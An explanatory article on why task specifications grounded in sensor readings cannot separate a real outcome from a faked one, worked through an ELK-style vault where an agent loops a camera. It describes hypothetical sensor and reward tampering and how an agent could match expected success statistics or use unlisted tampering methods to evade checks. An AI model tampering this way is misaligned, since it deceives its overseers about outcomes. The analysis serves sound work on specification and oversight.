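# Why specifications over an agent's observations cannot separate real outcomes from tampered sensors

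## What does it mean to specify a task over an agent's observations?

A formal task specification describes what an agent should do, in a language precise enough for a program to check a record of the agent's behaviour and determine whether the task succeeded. Roboticists use such specifications to plan motion and manipulation, and to define how a self-driving car should behave at a junction. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, the specification can also generate the reward. Two common forms are formulas of temporal logic and small automata known as reward machines.

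Both consist of propositions (yes-or-no statements such as "the robot is at the depot") linked by rules about time. Neither specifies how to determine whether a proposition is true. Another component has to do that, usually from sensor data, and an agent that acts in the world can often act on its own sensors too. Suppose the specification mentions a diamond in a vault, and the only evidence about the diamond is a camera image. The agent can then be judged successful either by keeping the diamond safe or by faking the image. Whether a specification can separate those two cases depends on what its propositions refer to.

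### States, readings and records

A state is everything the model describes about the world at one moment. At each step the agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the sensors return an observation. If the observation always equals the state, the environment is fully observable, and the standard model is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and the action.

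Most real environments are only partially observable, because the sensors leave something out or get something wrong. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three rooms on a hallway. A button in one room makes a cookie appear at random in one of the other two, and the agent sees only the room it is in. Once the agent has pressed the button, the cookie's location is fixed, but the agent's current observation does not include it.

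The usual model for such cases is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) defines a POMDP as having states S, actions A, observations O, a reward function and three probability distributions. The transition distribution P(s′ | s, a) gives the chance of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. The observation distribution ω(o | s) gives the chance of observing o in state s. The third distribution gives the chance of starting in each state. The agent chooses its actions based on o and never sees s, so s is called the hidden state.

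A run of such a system leaves a record, and it matters how much of that record a specification may use. *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks* (Sakçak, Shell and O'Kane, 2025) starts from the complete trace, which is the infinite sequence of states, actions and observations. Removing the states leaves the history, which is normally all the robot has. Removing the actions as well leaves only the observation trace, the sequence of readings.

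An agent that knows P and ω can also compute a belief state from its history: the probability of each hidden state given everything it has done and seen. After action a and reading o′, the new belief is

b′(s′) ∝ ω(o′ | s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, and the factor in front of it gives more weight to states in which the new reading was likely. Sakçak and colleagues use a version without probabilities, in which the belief is the set of states still possible. Either way, the belief is a function of the history, so it cannot contain information that the history lacks.

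### Formulas and automata

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators for time to ordinary true-or-false logic. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for verifying computer programs. A formula applies to an infinite sequence of steps, each with its own list of true propositions. The basic temporal operators are "next" and "until": "p until q" holds if q is true now or at some later step and p is true at every step before that. The two operators that matter most for tasks follow from "until":

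- "Eventually p" abbreviates "true until p". There is some step, now or later, at which p holds.
- "Always p" abbreviates "not eventually not p". There is no step, now or later, at which p fails.

The order of "always" and "eventually" matters when one is nested inside the other. Sakçak and colleagues give the example of a robot that works out its position from landmarks. "Eventually always localised" requires that from some moment on the robot always knows where it is, while "always eventually localised" lets it get lost any number of times, as long as it works out its position again each time.

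A reward machine does a similar job with a finite automaton. In the standard definition, which Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, set out, the machine has a finite set of states of its own, quite apart from the states of the world. At each step it takes in the set of propositions now true, moves to its next state and pays out a reward. (In the general version it pays out a whole reward function; the "simple" version pays a number.) Their running example is an agent in a grid of offices that must fetch coffee and bring it to an office without stepping on any of the decorations, which break:

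| Machine state | Propositions true now | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: no coffee yet | coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀: no coffee yet | decoration | end | 0 |
| u₁: has coffee | office, and no decoration | end | 1 |
| u₁: has coffee | decoration | end | 0 |
| u₀ or u₁ | anything else | unchanged | 0 |

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari et al., 2026) traces a short run through the same task. The agent starts one cell to the right of the coffee machine, steps left onto it, steps back, and walks two cells down into the office. The propositions true along the way form the sequence none, coffee, none, none, office. The reward machine stays in u₀ on the first entry, moves to u₁ on the second, stays there for the next two, and outputs a reward of 1 on the last.

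If the agent had walked straight down into the office, the same final step would have earned no reward. The reward depends on the agent's past as well as its current position, and the machine's state keeps track of the relevant past.

LTL and reward machines overlap. For the variant of LTL for finite runs, *Do It for HER* (2026) equates the automaton that a formula generates with a simple reward machine with only two reward values. For "always diamond", that machine needs one state for "diamond at every step so far" and another for "diamond missing at least once", which it never leaves. A limit that comes from the propositions therefore applies to both.

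### Where the propositions get their meaning

The labelling function determines which propositions are true at each step. It sits between the environment and the formula or machine, and somebody has to build it separately. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) describes propositions in the usual way, as abstract binary features of environment states. This matches the 2020 paper by Toro Icarte and colleagues, where the labelling function L(s, a, s′) takes the state before the action, the action, and the state after it.

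In the 2021 paper on partial observability, Toro Icarte and colleagues write the labelling function as L(o, a, o′), with observations in place of states. This would make no difference in the coffee grid, where the agent observes its position and its position is the whole state. Under partial observability, the observation-based function can disagree with the state-based one because it labels what the sensors returned rather than what happened.

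In Li and colleagues' framework, a true labelling function over states defines the reward, but the agent has no access to it. The agent has only a fallible model that estimates the relevant features from the history. Parac and colleagues note that most methods for learning reward machines assume a perfect labelling function.

A proposition's grounding is the rule that determines what it refers to. Sakçak and colleagues centre their analysis on grounding, and point out that two formulas can look identical even though one is about the true state and the other is about the robot's belief about that state. The same is true of a formula about the true state and one about a camera image.

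### The vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the difference clearly. An AI operates the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators, to protect a diamond from thieves. The owner watches through a camera. The AI predicts what the camera will show under each plan and searches for plans whose predicted footage people would rate well. Many plans are too complicated for people to understand, so people have to judge them by the footage. A plan that stops the thief can then get the same rating as one that loses the diamond and tampers with the camera.

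The report's own question is how to extract the information the AI's predictor has about events off camera. The setting works just as well if a formula replaces the human raters.

A simplified version needs only four states: the diamond is present or gone, and the camera is honest or looped, where "looped" means that it replays an old image of the diamond. The camera's reading is either a diamond or an empty pedestal. Every run begins with the diamond present and the camera honest. The agent acts once, and the resulting state lasts for the rest of the run. The action "guard" keeps the diamond with probability 0.8 and leaves the camera honest. The action "loop" makes the camera show the diamond whether or not it is still there, and keeps the diamond with probability 0.3. The exact probabilities are arbitrary, as long as looping protects the diamond less well than guarding does.

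| Action | Resulting state | Probability | Camera shows | "Always diamond", about the vault | "Always diamond", about the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| guard | present, honest | 0.8 | diamond | true | true |
| guard | gone, honest | 0.2 | empty pedestal | false | false |
| loop | present, looped | 0.3 | diamond | true | true |
| loop | gone, looped | 0.7 | diamond | false | true |

If "diamond" refers to the contents of the vault, the formula "always diamond" is true with probability 0.8 when the agent guards and 0.3 when it loops. If "diamond" refers to the camera image, the probabilities are 0.8 and 1. An agent that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula will therefore guard under the first grounding and loop under the second, even though the formula is the same and the checker evaluates it correctly in both cases.

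Guarding gives the same result under both groundings, because a camera that hasn't been tampered with shows what is in the vault. A designer who tested the image-based formula only on agents that guard would find no fault with it. Looping also gives the right reading three times in ten, when the diamond survives, but that reading isn't evidence, because the camera would have shown a diamond anyway. The first and last rows of the table have the same observation trace, a diamond at every step, so no formula over the readings can tell them apart, as the next section proves.

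### Tampering, noise, loopholes and edited rewards

Looping the camera is sensor tampering because it changes what the sensor reports without making the reported fact true. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) formally defines this as RF-input tampering, where RF stands for reward function. The paper writes the observation as O(S; Θ), where Θ describes how the task-relevant features of the state S appear in the observation. An agent tampers when it pushes Θ outside the range that the designer intended. The definition uses a range because some changes are legitimate. For example, an agent that turns its head also changes what its camera shows. In the vault, Θ is the condition of the camera, and "honest" is the only intended value.

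Their hypothetical examples include a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. Another agent, whose reward depends on the diamonds it can see, in effect tapes pictures of diamonds to its own lens. The restriction to features that matter for the task is important here because a camera with a picture held in front of it is still accurate in the ordinary sense, since it shows whatever is in front of it. But the picture breaks the link between the diamond and the image, as does a fake diamond on the pedestal, which Christiano and colleagues also consider.

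Sensor noise also weakens that link, but the agent does not cause it. Li and colleagues describe a robot that mines for gold but cannot reliably tell it from iron pyrite. At one cell that contains pyrite, the robot puts the probability of gold at 0.6. A labelling rule that counts any probability of at least 0.5 as gold will record gold when the robot digs there. An agent rewarded on such labels could learn to seek out pyrite without altering its sensors. The equivalent in the vault would be a camera that shows an empty pedestal in one frame out of a hundred, whatever the agent does.

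A loophole is a flaw in the task itself, present even when the measurement is right. An agent that welds the vault shut, locking the owner out for good, satisfies "always diamond" whether the formula is grounded in observations or in the true state, and the camera stays accurate throughout. Everitt and colleagues class tampering with the input as one variety of gaming a reward function, so it is best to reserve "loophole" for the other varieties, in which the sensors report accurately and the agent is still rewarded for something nobody wanted. To fix a loophole, the designer has to write a better formula, because grounding the same one in the true state would not help.

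An agent might instead tamper with the program that computes the reward, which Everitt and colleagues treat separately as reward function tampering. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could in principle use it to maximise the score directly. In the vault, the agent would overwrite the checker so that it returned "satisfied" while a working camera showed an empty pedestal. Anyone who looked at the footage would notice the mismatch. If the agent loops the camera instead, the footage itself is false, and a person who had only the footage would also conclude that the task was satisfied.

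## Why can no formula over observations separate a real outcome from a faked one?

No formula over the vault's footage can always distinguish a kept diamond from a stolen one. The proof is short, and very little of it is specific to vaults or temporal logic. The definitions come from Sakçak and colleagues.

### Tasks and condensers

The framework starts from a model much like a POMDP, but without rewards or probabilities. The model specifies only which starting states, transitions and readings are possible. Ω is the set of all complete traces the model allows, and a task T is any subset of Ω, consisting of the runs that count as success. This definition is deliberately broad and puts no condition on how T is described or checked.

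A condenser c is a function that takes a complete trace and returns something else, usually with less in it. One condenser deletes the states and leaves the history. Another deletes the actions and readings and leaves the sequence of states. For an owner who has only the camera, the relevant condenser deletes both states and actions:

c(x₁, u₁, y₁, x₂, u₂, y₂, …) = (y₁, y₂, …),

where x stands for a state, u for an action and y for a reading. The paper itself mostly keeps the actions, but its definition admits any function on Ω.

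A task T is posable under c when

c⁻¹(c(T)) = T.

The set c(T) contains every condensed record that a successful run can leave. The set c⁻¹(c(T)) contains every run in Ω, successful or not, that leaves one of those records. This second set always includes all of T, so the equation fails exactly when some failed run leaves the same record as a successful one.

A correct checker exists if and only if the task is posable. A checker that receives only condensed records is a function g from records to verdicts. Suppose g is right about every run. If ω is a successful run and c(ω′) = c(ω), then g(c(ω′)) = g(c(ω)) = "success", so ω′ must be in T too. Hence T is posable. Conversely, suppose T is posable, and let g accept exactly the records in c(T). Then g accepts exactly the runs in c⁻¹(c(T)), which equals T, so g is correct. The checker may still be long or hard to compute.

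### The proof for the vault

Let T be the set of runs in which the diamond is in the vault at every step. Every action after the first, written "wait", changes nothing. Two of the possible runs are:

- ω = (present, honest), guard, diamond; (present, honest), wait, diamond; …
- ω′ = (present, honest), loop, diamond; (gone, looped), wait, diamond; …

The run ω is in T, but ω′ is not, because the diamond is gone from the second state on. Both runs have the observation trace (diamond, diamond, …), so c(ω) = c(ω′), and ω′ is in c⁻¹(c(T)) but not in T. The task is therefore not posable over the readings, and no function of the readings gives the right verdict on both runs.

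The vault has four runs, one for each combination of action and outcome, so there are sixteen possible tasks. Three of the runs show a diamond on the screen, and one shows an empty pedestal. A task that can be posed over the readings must include or exclude all three diamond runs together, which leaves only four tasks: "always succeed", "never succeed", "succeed if the screen shows a diamond" and "succeed if it shows a pedestal". The task the owner wants contains only two of the three diamond runs, so it is not one of these four. A designer who insists on never rewarding a theft must reject all three, including the run in which the agent guarded the diamond and kept it.

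### Why a richer language does not help

A cleverer formula does not help, because every part of a formula or reward machine operates on the record after the condenser has discarded the states. The labelling function assigns equal propositions to equal readings, so even a formula with a hundred nested operators receives the same input for ω as for ω′.

For a reward machine, the argument is by induction over steps. The machine starts both runs in the same state. If it is in the same state in both runs at some step and receives the same propositions, it moves to the same next state and outputs the same reward. The rewards are therefore equal at every step, and so are their sums, discounted or not. Extra states would let the machine store more of the past readings, but those are also the same in both runs.

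The same goes for a neural network that scores the footage, and for a person who watches it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves the general version, that anything an agent computes from what it perceives has the same value for all inputs it perceives as the same. Randomness doesn't help, because a checker that flips coins accepts ω and ω′ with the same probability, even though it might accept ω and reject ω′ on a particular occasion.

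A more expressive formal language can sort observation traces in more complicated ways, but it still gives each trace a single verdict, so ω and ω′, which share a trace, get the same one. LTL, for example, cannot express whether something has happened an even number of times, while a reward machine can do so with two states. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective and proves that LTL and reward machines can each express a task that the other cannot. However, the comparison gives every formalism the true states rather than sensor readings, and the propositions in its LTL formulas are transitions from one state to the next.

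Control theorists have the same condition under another name. Hu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Active Prognosis and Diagnosis of Modular Discrete-Event Systems*, model a run as a finite string of events, and P erases the events that the sensors miss. They call a set of runs M "pre-normal" when

M = P⁻¹[P(M)] ∩ L(G),

where L(G) contains every string the system can produce. This is posability with different letters. The closely related notion of normality, which applies the equation to the beginnings of runs, is much older: *Conditions for Hierarchical Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* (2019) attributes it to Lin and Wonham in 1988.

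Hu and colleagues note that pre-normality is symmetric, meaning that a set of runs has it exactly when the remaining runs do. Rewriting the vault formula to detect theft would therefore not help. Waiting longer would not help either, as their definition of diagnosability shows. A system is diagnosable if there is some number n such that, once a fault has occurred and at least n more events have followed, every run that looks the same also contains a fault. This allows for faults that take time to show. With a looped camera, no n is large enough, because the footage of the theft matches the footage of a successful guard however long the run continues.

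### States, histories and beliefs

A task can be impossible to express over observations even without deception. Sakçak and colleagues describe a robot with no sensor in a corridor of ten cells. It may start in any cell, can step left or right, and stays put if it walks into an end wall. Its task is to visit the leftmost cell, cell 1, at some point. Over states, the formula is "eventually cell 1".

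Now suppose the robot steps right forever. If it started in cell 1, it has already succeeded, and if it started in cell 2, it never will. Both runs have the same actions and no readings, so their histories are identical and the task is not posable over histories.

The paper proves that tasks posed over the robot's beliefs about its position are "no finer" than tasks posed over histories, meaning that every task that can be posed over beliefs can also be posed over histories. The belief is a function of the history, so two runs with the same history produce the same sequence of beliefs. If a task depends only on the beliefs, either both runs satisfy it or neither does.

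In the vault example, suppose the agent has looped the camera and remembers doing so. Its belief then contains two states, one with the diamond present and one with it gone, and more footage never rules out either. A formula could correctly express that the agent does not know whether the diamond is safe, but it could not determine whether the diamond is safe.

Beliefs can also be strictly coarser than histories. If the corridor robot's sensor returns its distance from the left wall with an unreliable sign, it may read 4 or −4 in cell 4. The task "get a negative reading at least once" is easy to express over histories. But the robot can infer from either reading that it is in cell 4, so its beliefs are the same either way, and the task is not posable over beliefs. It is not posable over states either.

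The paper then asks which combinations of the three groundings can express a task in LTL. Leaving aside tasks that none of them can express, there are seven combinations. According to the paper, four can occur and three cannot:

| Over states | Over histories | Over beliefs | Can it occur, according to the paper? | Example or reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | no | a corollary about LTL over beliefs |
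| no | yes | no | yes | a negative reading from the unreliable sensor |
| no | yes | yes | yes | a light sensor resolves which side of a room the robot is on |
| yes | no | no | yes | the corridor robot without a sensor |
| yes | no | yes | no | the same corollary |
| yes | yes | no | no | a lemma that combines states and histories |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | revisiting a goal, with a perfect goal detector |

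The four positive rows are correct, but the negative ones need correcting. The row "yes, yes, no" can occur. For example, suppose a robot with no sensor starts in one of two cells, a or b, without knowing which. It can stay or swap cells, and its task is to swap on its first action. Success can be judged from the states, because a swap changes the cell, and directly from the actions. It cannot be judged from the beliefs, because the belief is {a, b} before and after every action. The paper's proof sketch combines the states of one run with the actions of another and assumes that the result is a possible run. In this example, the robot would have to stay where it is and end up in the other cell, which is impossible.

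The other two negative rows are correct for posability, by the lemma about beliefs, but the table is about LTL formulas, which can express less. Suppose a robot is known to start in a. The action "toggle" switches it between a and b, and "check" locks it permanently into A if it was in a and into B if it was in b. Over states or beliefs, the formula "eventually A" expresses the task. Over actions, the task is to toggle an even number of times before the first check. No LTL formula can express that, because LTL corresponds to automata that cannot count in this way, as *A first-order logic characterization of safety and co-safety languages* (2022) explains. So "yes, no, yes" can occur for formulas, and the paper's argument against "no, no, yes" relies on the same corollary. The vault proof uses only the definition of posability, so it doesn't depend on any of these results.

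### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that tampering is possible in the system, that it reproduces the honest readings exactly, and that the requirement is about the state. The proof fails if any of these assumptions is dropped.

If nobody can loop the camera, the vault has only two runs, one where guarding works and one where it fails. The camera shows a diamond in the first and a pedestal in the second, so a formula that checks the image for the diamond is always right. The goal detector in the last row of the table is a similar case, because it returns 1 exactly when the robot is in the goal region. But a single tampering run in Ω makes the task unposable, however unlikely the run is and whether or not any agent would choose it.

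Ω also comes from a model that the designer wrote. If the designer leaves out the looped states, "always diamond" holds of the vault in exactly the runs in which it holds of the image. Sakçak and colleagues would call the two formulas equivalent, and the designer could prove that the image formula is correct. That proof would be valid for the model but would not apply to the building, where the agent can still loop the camera. Removing runs from a model never makes a posable task unposable, but adding them can, so a proof of posability can be relied on only if the model includes every run that can happen in the building.

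The paper's definition of a specification makes this omission easy to miss. It requires a specification to be right only about sequences in Ω and allows any verdict on the rest. The reasoning is that the robot can't produce the other sequences, so classifying them would be pointless. That is sensible if the model is complete, but if the model leaves out tampering, the tampered runs fall outside Ω and the specification is allowed to misclassify them.

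The premise of exact reproduction matters because many fakes in practice are imperfect. Suppose the looped camera repeats the same ten-second clip, while real footage has a little noise and never repeats. A formula that compares each frame with the one ten seconds earlier would catch the loop. Memory and temporal operators help here because the two observation traces differ.

Noise can reveal a fake even if no single frame looks wrong. The noisy camera mentioned earlier produces a blank frame one time in a hundred. If its errors are independent, it records 500 frames without a blank only about 0.7% of the time (0.99⁵⁰⁰), so a long recording with no blanks is suspicious. The task is still strictly unposable, because an untampered camera could produce such a recording, but a checker that tolerated a small error rate could make good use of the evidence. This check stops working once the agent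 finds a clip with blank frames in the right proportion. The proof requires only that one exact fake be available, so catching imperfect fakes does not refute it.

Finally, the requirement has to be about the state. If the owner only wants a picture of a diamond on the screen, looping the camera meets the requirement. States are not always the better grounding. For the corridor robot with the unreliable sensor, the task of getting a negative reading can be specified over readings but not over states. The right grounding depends on what the person setting the task cares about, which in the vault is the diamond itself.

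### Can statistics over many runs expose the fake?

The proof compares only two runs, but an owner who watches many runs has more evidence. In the vault, looping shows a diamond every time, while guarding shows one only 80% of the time. An agent that guards would succeed twenty times in a row with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. After twenty perfect runs, an owner who knows how hard the job is has good reason to check the camera.

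This objection is fair because it relies on information that no single run contains. Computer scientists call requirements on sets of runs hyperproperties, and a rule about the share of runs that show a diamond is one example. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys the logics for expressing them.

The test depends on knowing the agent's honest success rate. An agent that guards with 95% reliability would produce twenty successes in a row about 36% of the time, and a rule calibrated to 80% would often wrongly flag it as cheating. An owner with no independent estimate of the honest rate can't tell an excellent guard from a looped camera by the success rate alone.

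Even with a known rate, the test works only against an agent that always fakes success. If the agent's only actions are "guard" and "loop", any mixture that includes some looping shows a diamond in more than 80% of runs, so it can't match the rate from guarding. But if the agent can also choose which old footage the camera replays, it can show an empty pedestal with probability 0.2 in each run, independently of the others, and a diamond otherwise. Each possible series of recordings then has the same probability as if the agent were guarding, so every average, streak or significance test computed from the recordings has the same distribution too.

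In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) makes the same point about safety tests for language models. If two hypotheses about a model give identical probability distributions over everything the evaluator can observe, no decision rule based on those observations can separate them, however many runs the evaluator collects. The argument is the same as in the vault example, except that it uses a distribution over records instead of a single record.

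The agent does not need to fake its failures. Suppose it can also leave the vault unguarded with an untampered camera, in which case the diamond survives with probability 0.3, the same as when it loops. If it loops in a random five-sevenths of runs and does nothing in the rest, the screen shows a diamond with probability 5/7 + (2/7 × 0.3) = 0.8. The owner sees the expected success rate, and if they open the vault after a reported failure, it is empty, as the camera showed. But the diamond survives in only 30% of runs. Statistics over many runs make faking harder, because the agent has to know the expected rate and match it, but they don't make it impossible.

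### The limit lies in the grounding

Temporal logic isn't the cause of this failure, since it can separate the runs with one operator and one proposition. When "diamond" refers to the contents of the vault, "always diamond" accepts both runs in which the diamond survives and rejects both in which it is stolen. The formula fails when "diamond" refers to the camera image, because the image doesn't determine whether the diamond is in the vault.

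Someone or something must be able to evaluate the state-based formula. Sakçak and colleagues ask that a specification be easy to check given a complete trace, including the states. A program that simulates a vault has that trace because it generates the states itself. The owner of a real vault has footage instead, and needs a record that differs between the real and the faked run to reach the state-based verdict. The most obvious candidate is the agent's own actions, since one agent guarded the vault and the other looped the camera.

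## Does it help to record the agent's actions as well?

Recording the agent's actions does help. The proof compared two vault runs with the same footage, but the agent sent the command "guard" in one and "loop" in the other. If the owner logs the commands along with the footage, the resulting histories differ at the first step. This is a strong objection because a robot normally has its history, even though it never sees the true state.

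### The vault with a command log

With actions recorded, the vault's four runs produce three different histories: "guard" followed by a diamond on the screen, "guard" followed by an empty pedestal, and "loop" followed by a diamond on the screen. A checker can accept or reject each history separately, so eight tasks can be specified, compared with four from the footage alone. The formula "always (diamond on the screen and not loop)" specifies one of them. It accepts only the run in which the agent guards the diamond and keeps it.

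The owner's actual task is still not among the eight. The history "loop, diamond, wait, diamond, …" is the same whether or not the diamond survives, so the owner can tell from the log that the footage is worthless, but not whether the diamond survived.

The formula with the ban is good enough for steering the agent here. An agent that guards satisfies it with probability 0.8, and an agent that loops never does. The formula wrongly rejects a looping agent whose diamond survives, but this matters little because an agent rewarded by the formula has no reason to loop.

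We can narrow any task in the same way, by accepting only successful runs whose records no failed run could also produce. This narrower task can always be specified over the record, and a checker for it never rewards a failure. No run qualified when the record was footage alone, but adding the action log lets the run the owner most wants qualify.

### What if the thief loops the camera?

The log records only the agent's commands. In the model that Sakçak and colleagues use, a thief's actions are part of the transition function, which gives the states that can follow each of the agent's actions. Suppose that when guarding fails, the thief loops the camera himself half the time. Guarding then has three possible outcomes: the diamond is safe and the camera is accurate (0.8), the diamond is gone and the camera is accurate (0.1), or the diamond is gone and the camera is looped (0.1). The first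 and third outcomes produce the same history of actions and observations.

| History | Chance that the diamond is there if only the agent can loop the camera | Chance if the thief can loop it too |
|---|---|---|
| guard, then a diamond on the screen | 1 | 8/9 |
| guard, then an empty pedestal | 0 | 0 |
| loop, then a diamond on the screen | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Every successful run now has the same history as a failed one, so the smaller task is empty again. The formula that bans looping accepts 90% of the runs in which the agent guards, and the diamond is gone in one out of nine of those accepted runs.

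The formula can also rank a worse plan above a better one. Suppose a second plan for guarding the diamond leaves the camera cable within the thief's reach. The diamond survives only 60% of the time, but the thief loops the camera feed whenever he steals it, so the screen always shows a diamond. The agent never sends the forbidden command, so this plan satisfies the formula with probability 1, against 0.9 for the better plan. The two plans produce different action logs, so the owner could ban the second one too, but only if they know that an exposed cable lets the thief tamper with the camera.

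### When the history fixes the state

Recording the actions solves the problem in the special case where each action has exactly one possible result in each state, the starting state x₁ is known, and the log is complete. Then x₂ = f(x₁, u₁), x₃ = f(x₂, u₂) and so on, where f is the transition function and u₁, u₂, … are the logged actions. The actions determine the whole sequence of states, even without the camera's observations. Two runs with the same history must therefore have the same sequence of states, so every task about states is posable over histories.

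*Deterministic POMDPs Revisited* (2012) makes the same point about planning, that when transitions are deterministic, the only uncertainty comes from the starting state. Noisy sensors do not change this. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs* (2020) treats systems with a fixed start and deterministic transitions but random readings, and the same actions still always lead to the same state.

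The condition on the starting state matters even when the environment is deterministic. The corridor robot without a sensor moves deterministically, but its task still can't be posed over histories because it might have started anywhere. A modeller can also make the vault deterministic by including the thief's skill and his plans for the night in the starting state. Each command then has one fixed result, but nobody knows the starting state. The favourable case is therefore mostly found in simulators and tightly controlled test rigs.

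An accurate sensor reading from before any tampering can help establish a run's starting state. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, a forum post about the vault problem, considers a thief who puts a screen in front of the camera before the episode starts, so the sensors never show the real diamond. It concedes that no method can handle this case, even in principle.

### Who knows what the commands do?

Even if the history fixes the state, a checker needs f to work out which state that is. Suppose the vault has an undocumented command, "relay 7". The command does nothing under one wiring, and the diamond stays where it is, but under another it loops the camera and unlocks the door, and the diamond is stolen. Each version of the vault is deterministic, with a known start and a complete log, so the owner's task can be posed in each.

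An owner who doesn't know how the building is wired has to allow for both versions. The history "relay 7, diamond, wait, diamond, …" is then a success in one version and a failure in the other, so the task is no longer posable. The unknown wiring acts as another piece of hidden state. Opening the vault after a single test would reveal it, but more footage would not, because both versions produce the same footage.

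The vault that Christiano and colleagues describe has this problem on a much larger scale. The people who label its training examples see the action sequence and the video before and after it, so they already have something close to a full history. That doesn't help with the sequences they can't follow. Twenty on/off actuators operated for fifty steps allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences, or about 10³⁰¹. Posability guarantees only that a correct checker exists as a mathematical function. Finding it takes knowledge of the vault that no specification language supplies.

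The discussion under *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* concerns the same gap. The post describes a thief who knows the diamond so well that the predicted readings are identical whether or not a plan loses it. It suggests that the problem might still be solvable in principle, because the actions carry information about the theft. A commenter objected that the readings may match after the tampering but are not identical before it. On this view, the earlier readings led the predictor to expect tampering because it has learned which signs matter, which people have not.

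A van might park outside the vault on the nights before a theft. The guards see it on the street camera but don't recognize it as a warning, while the predictor has learned that a theft usually follows. If such signs always distinguish thefts from quiet nights, the observation traces differ and the proof doesn't apply. A correct checker then exists even without the command log, though the owner couldn't write it.

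The commenter's point doesn't cover every case. In the simplified vault, no reading comes before the loop, so there is no earlier sign to find. If a theft leaves no mark in the readings or the log, the predictor can give only a probability that it happened. As the post notes, it might not compute even that, because a model can predict the footage without working out whether the diamond is gone if the screen will show a diamond either way.

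### Utility functions over histories

The examples so far have asked for a verdict of true or false. A numerical reward can express degrees, and Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, work out what that allows. Their agent maximises a utility function over histories, while the designer's own utility function u̇ is about sequences of states. To compare them, Everitt and Hutter convert u̇ into a function of histories, which they call a "type cast":

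value of history h = E_μ[u̇(s₁, s₂, …) | h].

Here μ is the true environment, with its actual probabilities, and E_μ is the average over the state sequences that could lie behind h.

If u̇ is 1 when the diamond stays in the vault and 0 otherwise, these values are the numbers in the table above. In the version with the active thief, guarding shows a diamond with probability 0.9, and that history is worth 8/9, so guarding is worth 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8. Looping is worth 0.3. These equal the probabilities that the diamond survives, because each history's value is the average value of the states behind it, and averaging those values over histories gives the overall average. A reward over histories can therefore lead the agent to the right choice even when no checker could give the right verdict on a particular run.

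The difficulty is getting μ right. Everitt and Hutter point out that a reward function has access only to actions and observations and may lack a good model for inferring the state from them. A designer who thinks "loop" is a harmless maintenance command would value the history "loop, diamond" at 1 instead of 0.3. Any estimate above 0.8 would make looping look better than guarding.

Everitt and Hutter's misalignment measures such errors. Leaving out a rescaling step, it is the expected absolute difference between the agent's utility and the type-cast utility, over the histories that the agent's own behaviour produces. In the vault where only the agent can loop the camera, a utility function that assigns 1 to a diamond on the screen has zero misalignment for an agent that guards and 0.7 for an agent that loops. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent's true value is at least its own expected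 utility minus its misalignment. For the looping agent, this bound is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, which equals the chance that the diamond survives.

Everitt and Hutter also consider whether an agent could build itself new channels for acting and sensing, and use them to feed the original sensors false data. The agents they study choose only among policies that use the original channels, so by definition they can't do this. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to enforce this restriction in practical systems, where a command log would miss anything the agent did through another channel. The restriction also wouldn't stop an agent from looping the camera, because "loop" is one of its original actions. In one of their hypothetical examples, a surveillance agent rewarded for low crime short-circuits its cameras so that it sees no crime.

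They place more hope in a person who keeps correcting the reward. If the agent fools its reward function, the person reports that things are going badly, and the reward for that behaviour falls. The agent then has to do something useful or find another way to fool the function. They say that how well this works depends on how quickly the function adapts and how easily the agent finds new ways to fool it. It also depends on the person noticing, and the agent may be able to corrupt what the person sees.

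### Lists of forbidden actions

The simplest use of the log is to ban the "loop" command. This ban doesn't rely on the footage, so even a perfect fake can't evade it. A temporal formula can also forbid combinations of commands that are each harmless alone, such as pausing the recorder and opening the door before the recorder restarts. These bans work well for methods that people know and the log reliably shows.

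The problem is tampering methods that nobody has listed. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, says that when a designer penalises one class of bad behaviour, the next-best option can be a very similar one that the penalty misses. The LessWrong post *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that the replacement may be just as dangerous.

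Suppose the agent has twenty ways of making the screen show a diamond with certainty, and the owner has banned nineteen. The agent can still score 1 by using the twentieth, compared with 0.8 for guarding the diamond in the original vault. The bans matter only if the agent fails to find that remaining method.

A list helps more if the methods it misses are unreliable. Suppose the only remaining trick works half the time. When it fails, an honest camera shows an unguarded vault, where the diamond survives with probability 0.3. The screen then shows a diamond with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, and guarding is the better plan. So an incomplete list can be good enough if every fake it misses puts a diamond on the screen less often than honest work does. An owner who doesn't know the missing methods can't check that.

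The SmartVault's owner could instead accept only command sequences that people understand and consider safe. This would exclude unfamiliar tampering by default, but also every good plan that people don't understand, and the owner built an AI because they couldn't work out how to use all the actuators. Christiano and colleagues consider avoiding systems that pick incomprehensible plans, but worry that such systems will be so effective that somebody will deploy them anyway.

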